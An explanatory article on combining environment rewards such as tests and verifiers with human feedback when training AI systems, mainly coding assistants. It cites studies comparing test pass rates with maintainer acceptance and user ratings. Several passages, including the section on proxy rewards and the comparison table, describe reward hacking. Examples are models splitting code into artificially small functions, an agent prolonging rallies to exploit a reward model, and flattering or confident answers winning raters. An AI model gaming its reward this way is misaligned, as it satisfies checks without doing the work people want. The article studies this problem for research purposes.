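# How human feedback supplements environment rewards in training AI systems

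## What are environment rewards and human feedback?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A system attempts a task and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score can come from the task environment, as when a program wins a game or passes a test, or from people who judge what the system did. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use both sources. Automatic scores are cheap and plentiful, but they cover only what somebody thought to measure. People can notice faults that no program checks for, although their judgments are expensive and inconsistent.

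### Learning from a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off, and it earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The rule that turns a reading into a choice is the *policy*. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The sequence of readings and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*, and the rule that awards the points is the *reward function*. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random. Training makes the choices that earn points more probable, and after many attempts the policy heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm, without anyone having to demonstrate the right choice. Training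 aims to maximize the expected total reward over a trajectory, often with a discount that makes later points count for less.

The same loop applies to a coding assistant, a language model that can open and edit a software project's files. Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice and a developer asks the assistant to fix the bug. The assistant searches the code, edits two files and submits a patch. Its trajectory contains every file it opened and every change it made. A program then runs the project's tests on the patch, and the developer reads it and decides whether to keep it.

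Say the assistant makes eight attempts at this bug and three pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.375. One common family of training methods compares each attempt with the average of its group. The passing attempts score 0.625 above the average, so training makes the choices that led to them more likely. The failing attempts score 0.375 below it, so the choices that led to them become less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt matches the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert reports that many developers therefore filter their training problems in advance, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

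### Rewards from the environment

An *environment reward* is a reward that a program computes from what happened. Game scores are the classic example, and much early research used them because backgammon, Go and the Atari video games have clear rules for who is winning. Rewards can also come from sensors and records. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose resting heart rate and sleep duration as rewards for a health assistant, exam results for a tutoring system, and measured tensile strength for a system that designs materials.

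For language models, the most common automatic reward comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks an output and returns pass or fail. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) lists several kinds in current use, including exact matching of a final answer and running generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. Lambert gives an example of each. In the first, a model works out the sum of all primes below 20 in writing and marks its final answer, which the verifier extracts and compares with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs it to check that the inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. Some training set-ups give a reward only when every test passes, while others give partial credit.

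Researchers call these *verifiable rewards*. To train on them, developers sample many answers to many questions, shift the policy towards the answers that passed, and repeat the process on the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. Because no person takes part in the loop, computing power limits the volume of training. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

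Verifiable rewards also have drawbacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that these rewards contain little noise but that successes can be rare, so a policy may go a long time without any reward on hard problems. A single reward at the end of a long attempt also gives little guidance about which steps helped and which went wrong. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, reports attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Verifiers also check only a narrow part of the work, so the patch for the tax bug earns the same 1 whether it changes four lines or four hundred.

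### Forms of human feedback

*Human feedback* is any signal from people that is used in training. A developer who reads the patch could rate it from one to five or click a thumbs-up. The developer could also compare two patches for the same bug and say which is better. A correction takes more work, because the developer rewrites part of the patch, changing only what is clumsy. A demonstration takes the most work, because the developer writes the whole patch for the model to learn to imitate. People can also explain in words what is wrong, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods that train on such comments, whether they come from a person, a software tool or another model.

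Pairwise comparison became the standard form of human feedback for language models largely because, as Liu and colleagues observe, it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct answer. Annotators typically mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They can mark a tie on a five-point scale but not on an eight-point one. Developers usually reduce the rating to a record of which answer won.

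The method took its modern shape in 2017, in joint experiments by OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed more progress towards a goal. According to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, they had to review only about 0.1 per cent of the system's behaviour, which still meant several hundred to several thousand pairs. That was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the environment did not score. However, the method did not work in the Atari games Qbert and Breakout.

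Asking people for judgments is expensive. Lambert puts one item of human preference data at a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars, against less than a cent for a language model's imitation of the same judgment. Ordinary use of a product provides feedback without anyone asking for it, as when a user keeps or undoes an edit, asks for another answer, closes the tab, or writes an angry reply. Cursor tracks such behaviour when it tests new versions of its assistant on users. In one comparison, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. According to Daily Dose of DS, an online course on machine learning, Cursor also turns these signals into training rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. The signals need interpretation, however, since a developer may undo a good patch because the company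 has dropped the feature it belonged to.

### Judging the recipe and tasting the cake

Silver and Sutton draw a fundamental distinction between feedback people give before they know the outcome and feedback they give afterwards. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is giving a *prejudgement*. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is giving *grounded human feedback*, which reflects a consequence of the recipe. Most human feedback used to train language models has been prejudgement, because annotators rate advice without finding out what happened to anyone who followed it.

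Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits performance, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. If every expert marks down an unusual recipe, training removes it, even if it would have made a good cake. This limit matters most where an output's value shows up later or somewhere else, as with medical advice or the design of a large program. In the driving game Enduro, by contrast, raters could see the car overtaking others and only had to recognise it. DeepMind reports, in one of the 2017 results, that human feedback eventually produced superhuman play in this game, so the raters' own playing skill was evidently not the limit.

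Prejudgement comes before any harm, an advantage the cake example doesn't show. A patient would rather have a pharmacist reject a dangerous prescription than report on its effects. Prejudgement is also quick, which matters because a training run may need thousands of verdicts in a week.

A user who approves the coding assistant's edit on first reading is prejudging it, while a report two weeks later that the shop now charges the right tax is grounded feedback. Users' actions can also be either kind of feedback. Accepting an edit at a glance reflects a prediction, but a user who undoes it after customers complain is acting on experience. Silver and Sutton count grounded reports as environment signals because the user is part of the world in which the system acts. They also propose that users' satisfaction should guide how a system selects and combines its automatic rewards. The term "environment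 reward" usually has a narrower meaning that excludes grounded reports, because a person has to make them.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

A policy in training produces far more patches than developers can read. The usual solution is a *reward model*, a second neural network that learns to predict human judgments and can then score patches nobody has seen. Liu and colleagues explain that developers commonly build one by replacing the final output layer of an existing language model with a new layer that produces a single number.

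Comparisons contain no numbers, only winners and losers, so training needs a rule that links the two. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two patches, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives patch A a score of 2.0 and patch B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that A wins the comparison is 1/(1 + exp(-1.5)), or about 0.82. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95.

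Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the developer's choice. If the developer picked A, the penalty is 0.20, and the two scores move slightly further apart. If the developer picked B, the penalty is 1.70, and training lowers A's score and raises B's by much more. Over many thousands of comparisons, this amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences between scores.

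The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero. The training procedure treats a comparison between two bad patches, one slightly less bad, just like a comparison between two good ones, and Lambert stresses that the preferred answer in a dataset is often not a correct one. A test suite does give an absolute result for a single patch, which complicates adding the two kinds of reward together.

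The formula also applies to all judges as if they were one person. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the gap by a reliability value for each annotator. With a reliability of 0.5, the 82 per cent in the example drops to 68; with a reliability of zero, the annotator's choice is random. This helps with carelessness but does less for honest disagreement, where one developer wants a short patch and another wants thorough comments, and an average of the two may suit neither. Shared mistakes are worse, because collecting more data does not remove them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that annotators may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If most of them do so, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher.

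### When the score and the goal come apart

Test suites and reward models are *proxy rewards*, meaning they stand in for what people want and may differ from it. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but that people do not want. Cursor gives the example of a metric for code complexity. A model trained on such a metric can learn to split its code into artificially small functions, which improves the score without making the whole program simpler.

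A policy can also exploit errors in a reward model. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons in its training data and still fail once a policy is optimised against it, because optimisation favours outputs whose scores are too high, many of which are unlike anything an annotator saw. For example, in the 2017 experiments, when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the system playing one ball game learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely because the reward model scored a rally above winning the point.

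Opinions differ on how vulnerable verifiable rewards are to this problem. Lambert considers models robust to it in mathematics and code, and reports that many developers have dropped the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Cursor warns more generally that models will find any easy way to cheat for a good reward. The risk probably depends largely on the check. It is hard to get 77 without adding the primes correctly, but much easier to satisfy a formula for code simplicity without writing simple code.

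| | Environment rewards | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Computing time for each score, plus the work of writing the tests or building the simulator | A dollar to more than ten dollars per requested judgment (Lambert); very little for behaviour that a product already records |
| Volume | As much as computing power allows; AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs | Hundreds to thousands of comparisons in the 2017 experiments, tens of thousands for early chatbots; more from products with many users |
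| Delay | Usually seconds or minutes for tests; months for exam results or health measurements | Minutes for a prejudgement, though outside suppliers deliver in weekly batches; days or longer for grounded feedback |
| Noise | Low for tests and checked answers, higher for sensors; successes can be rare | High: people differ in taste, expertise and attention, and behaviour has several possible explanations |
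| Coverage | Only what somebody wrote a check for | Anything a person notices, including tone and clarity; not faults that stay hidden from the person judging |
| How a policy can game it | Satisfying the check without doing the task, as with artificially small functions | Confident, long or flattering answers; outputs that exploit errors in the reward model |

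## Why can the environment alone not show whether a user is satisfied?

Suppose the online shop has 40 tests, and two of the assistant's patches for the tax bug pass all of them, so a reward based on the tests gives both patches 1. Patch A deletes the line that added the tax a second time. Patch B keeps that line and subtracts the extra tax afterwards, in a new function in an unrelated file. Customers pay the right amount either way, but the developer would keep A and reject B, because the next person to change the tax rate would probably miss the new function.

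### The argument from identical measurements

An environment reward is calculated entirely from what the automatic checks record about a patch, such as 40 passes and a running time of two seconds. If patches A and B have the same records, they get the same reward, whether it comes from a simple count of passes or a neural network with a billion parameters. The developer values A more, so no reward calculated from these records can rank the patches as the developer does.

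Longer training doesn't help. Suppose the assistant starts out writing patches like A 10 per cent of the time, patches like B 30 per cent, and patches that fail a test 60 per cent. If the training includes a penalty for moving away from this starting point, then in the ideal result each patch's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. A and B have the same reward, so both are multiplied by the same factor and B stays three times as common as A. Once the failures have almost disappeared, the assistant writes about 25 per cent A and 75 per cent B. The pass rate has risen from 40 per cent to nearly 100, but the share of patches the developer would keep has risen only from 10 per cent to 25. Without the penalty, the ratio can drift during training, but nothing in the reward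 favours A.

The automatic data cannot show which patch the user prefers, even if the records include the patches themselves. In that case m(A) and m(B) differ, but functions that rank A first fit the data as well as functions that rank B first. A second developer might keep B, perhaps because the original line belongs to a colleague who objects to any change. Every test result, timing and line of code is the same whichever developer the assistant works for. A training procedure that uses only these records must therefore produce the same policy for both developers, and it will disappoint one of them. More test runs would not help, because their results would also be the same for both. A language model might correctly predict that most developers prefer A, but only because it learned from what people have written about code.

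Automatic rewards still provide some information about satisfaction. Hardly anyone wants a patch that fails, and in the example the tests more than doubled the share of patches worth keeping. How much automatic rewards leave out depends on how much users' opinions vary among outputs with the same score, which only data from users can show.

### Missing measurements, unknown weights and different users

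The simplest reason for a tie is that nobody measured the property that matters. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Their company, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) with open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. One task asks the model to write a function called LOG_WARNING() that prints warnings, and to use it wherever the program issues a warning. When a warning ran over several lines, the maintainer wanted a single call containing the whole message. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output passes both. But if somebody later changes where LOG_WARNING() writes, Claude's version will split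 the message in two. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) estimated how much code escapes the tests in this way. The researchers took 6,728 patches by 18 models, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. They undid one block of changes at a time and ran the tests again. On average, 11 per cent of the blocks in a patch were unnecessary for passing. The researchers then tried most of these unneeded blocks on other inputs, and 89 per cent of those they tried changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error. Human developers' patches contained slightly more unneeded code, about 14 per cent, so the finding reflects the limits of the tests at least as much as any habit of the models. Under a stricter check, however,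 the human patches contained less unneeded code than the models' patches. Across the 18 models, the pass rate was almost uncorrelated with the share of code that was needed.

Developers can close some of these gaps by adding tests, but people still have to decide what the tests should check. The FrontierCode maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task turning their standards into criteria that ordinary programs or language models now apply automatically.

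Measuring every relevant property still leaves open how much each one counts. Say patch A adds 4 lines and the checkout page loads in 2 seconds, while patch C adds 60 lines and the page loads in 1 second. A natural reward subtracts the loading time and some amount w for every added line:

reward = -(seconds) - w × (added lines)

With w = 0.01, A scores -2.04 and C scores -1.60, so C wins. With w = 0.05, A scores -2.20 and C scores -4.00, so A wins. The order changes at about w = 0.018, and the stopwatch and line counter readings can't determine which side of that value w should be on. In FrontierCode, the maintainers make this choice by marking some criteria as blockers, so that a patch that fails one scores zero, and giving the others weights.

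It can even be unclear whether a weight should be positive or negative. Goel and colleagues found that the typical model changes 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer did, but 61 per cent of the edits that the tests didn't require were changes to test files, and another 13 per cent were documentation. One reviewer will be glad to have the extra tests, while another will see more code to maintain. If both use the same assistant, a reward that assigns one number to each patch has to be wrong for one of them, however well its measurements and weights are chosen. Correcting this requires information about the particular user, so it isn't enough for one person to notice the problem, as it would be if the reward were only missing a property.

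### Traces that users leave behind

The strongest reply to the argument is that users are part of the environment. Silver and Sutton take this view of grounded reports, and the same reasoning applies to behaviour. A developer who likes patch A merges it into the project's main code, and one who dislikes patch B undoes it. Customers likewise come back if they are satisfied and cancel if they aren't. Once the records show whether each patch was kept or undone, A and B no longer have identical measurements, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

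Records that would look the same whatever users wanted cannot show what they want. A record that a user kept an edit can help show this, because it reflects a person's decision. That makes it human feedback, even though software collected it automatically. Like most human feedback, it arrives late, covers only some of the work, and can mislead.

When developers merge their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) without anyone else's approval, the merge shows that they considered the work finished, but not whether the code was any good. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests from users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In 95 per cent of cases, the person who opened the request also merged it, and in 90 per cent nobody else had approved it. The typical merge came less than half an hour after the request, which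 is rarely enough time to find out how good the code is.

A longer-lasting trace is *code survival*, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final version. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a segment, which is one user request and all the work the agent does before it stops. Code survival assigns credit more precisely than a merge does, because several conversations may contribute to one pull request and the user may have replaced half the code before merging. But of about 152,000 segments from real use, only 4 per cent had a survival figure and only 6 per cent had a known merge outcome.

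Deciding whether a line of code has survived also takes judgment, since the line may move to another file or a programmer may rename a variable in it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such choices matter by running 88 analyses on the same 854,139 lines of code. They made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code across projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 showed that people modified Devin's code sooner. Only 3 did when they accounted for the tendency of lines in one project to change together. The direction of the result was much more stable for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot.

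Return visits are ambiguous as well. Three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export-control directive cut off access to it from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Hua followed 297 developers who had used the model in those three days. They named it in 82 per cent of their pull requests during that time, but in only 27 per cent during the two weeks after access returned. The drop could mean that most of them had found it no better than the alternatives. It could also be that the novelty had worn off, that usage limits held them back, or that some had switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released the day before access returned.

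Although these traces are imperfect, they can be used to test whether automatic data already contain the missing information. Wang and colleagues trained critics, which are reward models that predict from the record of an attempt whether it succeeded. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts and their test results had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.48 on real work. AUC is the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would give 0.50. The low scores may be partly due to unfamiliar material, since a benchmark attempt usually has one request and no replies from a user, and partly due to noise in the merge and survival labels. Still, the critics trained only on test results could not usefully predict which work people would keep. Critics trained on code survival did better than those trained on merges, despite having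 fewer labels.

### How often maintainers reject patches that pass

METR, which evaluates AI systems, published the most direct measurement of the gap in March 2026. It asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's automatic grader. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, without being told who or what had written it.

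Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these patches but judged them to be, on average, about 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections concerned details. METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person, which seems reasonable when they don't know the source.

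The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, meaning they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the project, and some did not properly fix the issue, despite passing every test. The 24 points combine these different problems. Better tests could catch many of the patches that don't work, but assessing verbosity and style depends more on a reviewer's judgment. The mix of problems also changed over time. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and the step to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality.

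The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23.3. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the differences could come from the projects' standards or from the individual reviewers'. Either way, a patch that satisfies one maintainer may not satisfy another.

METR is cautious about its conclusions because the models had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader, although a small check found an exception in 1 of 27 issues. It found weak evidence that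 merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed it. The maintainers also judged the code only from reading it, without working with it afterwards, so the study compares tests with expert approval, which is only one part of user satisfaction.

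### How users' ratings compare with benchmark scores

For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected data from more than 36,000 sessions in which about 15,000 people used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work and stopped, the chat window invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. If a session had several ratings, the researchers averaged them. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5 per cent of the total, and the average rating was 4.07 stars.

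To make use of the other sessions, they trained a model to predict the rating from 15 features. Some describe the user, such as the tone and number of their messages. Others describe the task and signs of trouble, such as the agent misunderstanding the request or leaving the work unfinished. The rest record actions in the version-control system git, such as pushing code to a shared repository. The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. Three large language models that read the whole session did worse, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23, and they predicted lower ratings than users gave. Pushing code, which a company might treat as a sign of success, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the rating.

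Chen and colleagues call their method PULSE. It combines the real and predicted ratings for each version of the agent as follows:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions - average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the real ratings average 4.1, and the predictor averages 4.0 on the rated sessions but 3.8 on the unrated ones. The unrated sessions seem to have gone slightly worse, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate falls from 4.1 to 4.0. If the predictor is always 0.3 stars too high, the error appears in both averages and cancels out. This requires rated and unrated sessions to be alike. They were alike on most features, but people who gave ratings had sent noticeably more messages.

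The researchers report that the method made their confidence intervals almost 40 per cent narrower on average. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29, for which the standard formula gives a reduction of about 4 per cent. One possible explanation is that the predictor had already trained on the rated sessions it was scoring, which would make the intervals too narrow. This matters for the finding that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because there were too few real ratings to establish it on their own. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is less affected, because the real ratings alone put GPT-5 about 7.5 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 13.6.

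GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks. But when Chen and colleagues grouped the users' sessions by the kind of task each benchmark covers, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds. Positive numbers in the table are in GPT-5's favour.

| Kind of task | Difference in users' ratings (%) | Difference in benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0 | +21.8 |
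| Repairing failed automatic builds | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing issues in an existing codebase | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Fixing issues with an incomplete description | -6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research on the web | -7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | -4.6 | -0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | -17.9 | +19.0 |

User ratings and benchmark results went in opposite directions on three kinds of task. Two of these, incomplete descriptions and writing from scratch, require the agent to infer much of what the user wants, which fits the argument about missing measurements. However, some groups had only about 35 ratings, and Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory. The correlation between the two columns is -0.18, while the same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 gave +0.66. With only seven points, neither figure is precise. The users' tasks also differed from the benchmark's,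 which could explain part of the disagreement. METR's study is stronger in this respect because the maintainers judged the same patches that were tested.

The session traces from this comparison are also hard to interpret. Among the rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues take the lower number as a sign that people gave up sooner, and a smaller share of GPT-5 sessions included a code push (45 per cent against 61). But in 20 low-rated sessions they inspected, users sent message after message about errors that the agent kept failing to fix. A short session may therefore mean that the user was satisfied or gave up, and a long one may mean productive work or repeated failures. Misunderstood requests were also less common with GPT-5 (18 per cent of sessions against 28 with Claude), although users liked it less. These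 labels came from what users wrote, so the agent may have looked better when users left without complaining.

### Evidence from newer models

Coding models have improved a great deal since these comparisons, and FrontierCode gives some idea of how well they now meet maintainers' standards. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 per cent on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. On this version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 per cent. Many of the new criteria cover things that a user would expect without saying so. For instance, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Version 2.0 also shows larger gaps between models that had similar scores on version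 1.1. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 were 7 points apart on version 1.1 and are 17 points apart on version 2.0.

These scores show that newer models still often fall short of what maintainers ask for. They don't update METR's figure of 24 points, because the tasks and scoring are different. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in how people measure such products, but the maintainers wrote the criteria.

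Hua studied whether better models change what developers do, using the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which forced people to change models for reasons unrelated to their work. Most of the 297 developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Hua measured the share of their pull requests that were merged within seven days and compared it before, during and after the suspension. A comparison group of 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5 controlled for changes that affected everyone. Access to the stronger model raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval -1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, covering 1,208 developers, the estimated change was -0.9 points (interval -1.9 to +0.2). For the upgrades where Anthropic had published both scores, the newer model was 5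 to 18 points ahead on the benchmark.

The data don't rule out a benefit to users from the higher scores. Developers were already merging about 95 per cent of their pull requests before they upgraded, so the figure had little room to rise. Hua suggests that people mostly give agents work that the older model could already do, in which case a better model might save them time or frustration without changing how much they merge. Hua also looked at developers who had more room to improve because they had left at least one pull request unmerged in the week before an upgrade. Their merge rate changed by -1.3 points relative to similar developers who kept their old model, but the interval ran from -6.9 to +4.3, so a modest benefit is still possible. The benchmark is also flawed. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench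 Pro are broken, some because the tests reject correct solutions and others because they accept incomplete ones.

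## How could a little human feedback steer a large amount of automatic learning?

Tests cannot rank patches A and B as the developer would, and no developer can read the thousands of patches that a model writes during training. Silver and Sutton propose training the policy on automatic signals and using a few reports from users to adjust how the reward combines those signals. They describe this proposal only briefly, as one of several possible approaches. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, has criticized it in the most detail.

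### The case for rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton use a historical argument to support their claim that prejudgement limits how well a system can perform. A system trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Experts in either period would probably have given a low rating to the theory that replaced their own. People got from one theory to the next by running experiments and seeing predictions fail.

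Silver and Sutton's clearest example of a system without this ceiling is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. It didn't need experts to judge its moves because the rules determined who had won. Few tasks outside games have such a rule, and Silver and Sutton accept that this limited earlier reinforcement learning. Many other quantities can be measured, and they list more than twenty, including profit, error rates and exam results, but none of these is what a user means by "improve my fitness".

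The reward has to change with the user's goal. A system built to maximize a single quantity, such as daily steps, would be of little use to someone who wants to learn Spanish, even if it became broadly intelligent. Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that a simple reward might produce such intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills.

### Two nested loops

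In the proposed design, the reward function is itself a neural network. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks for better fitness, or on an exam result if the user asks for help with Spanish. During learning, users also give satisfaction reports, which are used to fine-tune the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and environment signals as the lower-level one.

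The simplest version replaces the network with a weighted sum. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be three measured signals and w₁, w₂ and w₃ their weights:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

π(w) = the policy with the highest expected total reward under the weights w

best weights = those for which users report the highest satisfaction with π(w)

The inner loop trains the policy while keeping the weights fixed. The outer loop collects reports on that policy and changes the weights, and the inner loop then trains again. The loops are nested because nobody can tell how good a set of weights is until a policy has trained on it and a user has experienced the result.

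A hypothetical fitness assistant chooses among three training plans. Its reward gives 1 point per thousand daily steps, 1 point per hour of sleep, and 0.5 points for each beat per minute the resting heart rate is below 70. The numbers here are invented.

| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward, first weights | Reward, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training with runs at dawn | 16,000 | 6 | 58 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
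| Moderate training | 11,000 | 7.5 | 60 | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| Light walking | 6,000 | 8 | 66 | 16.0 | 28.4 |

With the first weights, the assistant learns to recommend hard exercise. After two weeks, the user reports exhaustion and rates the assistant 2 out of 5. The outer loop lowers the weight on steps to 0.4 and raises the weight on sleep to 3. When the policy retrains, moderate exercise earns the most reward, and the user's rating rises to 4.

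A single complaint of exhaustion would not show which weight to change, and Silver and Sutton do not specify how the assistant would work this out. It could try several settings and compare the ratings, though each setting would take weeks to test. It could also ask for a rating every day and check which signals accompany low ratings. If the user is unhappy mainly after short nights, sleep needs more weight.

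The new weights don't have to be exact. With the other two weights at their new values, any sleep weight between 2 and 10 makes moderate training the best plan. Below 2 the assistant goes back to the runs at dawn, and above 10 it recommends light walking so that the user can sleep for another half an hour. A few rough reports can be enough to find a weight in such a wide range, which is the main reason to expect that a little feedback could steer a large amount of learning. But a real reward network would have far more than three adjustable numbers, and eight reports could not determine thousands of them without strong assumptions about which rewards are plausible.

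### How much learning each report buys

Suppose the user wears a tracker that records steps and heart rate every minute and gives the assistant one rating a week. In eight weeks the tracker takes 161,280 readings and the user gives 8 ratings, about 20,000 readings for each rating. That ratio overstates how much the assistant can learn from the tracker, because readings a minute apart are nearly the same. If the assistant makes one recommendation a day, the readings cover the results of only 56 recommendations, or seven for each rating.

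The advantage is much larger where results come quickly. A coding assistant can try to fix thousands of bugs overnight and get a test result for each attempt. Slower tasks need a substitute for real trials, and Silver and Sutton suggest a *world model*, a learned simulation that predicts what an action will lead to. A health assistant could use one to predict how recommending a local gym or a health podcast would affect the user's sleep, and compare many plans without making the user try them all. The assistant would also learn the world model's mistakes, so it would still need real results to correct them.

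Reweighting also helps with only some of the problems in the tax example. If the developer keeps choosing short patches like A over faster but longer ones like C, the outer loop can raise the penalty per line until A scores higher than C. But no weights on test results and running time can give A and B different scores, so the reward network would also need an input that differs between them, such as the code itself.

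The design is still limited by what people can notice afterwards, though no longer by what they can predict. The user in the example can feel exhaustion within days, but could not report knee damage that would take ten years to appear.

### The optimal reward problem

Training a policy on steps and sleep when the aim is a satisfied user follows an older idea in reinforcement learning, that the best reward for training can differ from the goal. Silver and Sutton refer to this idea in a footnote, where they describe user feedback as the agent's overall objective and the weighted signals as an "intrinsic reward" that the system builds to reach it. They cite a 2004 paper on intrinsic motivation by Nuttapong Chentanez, Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh.

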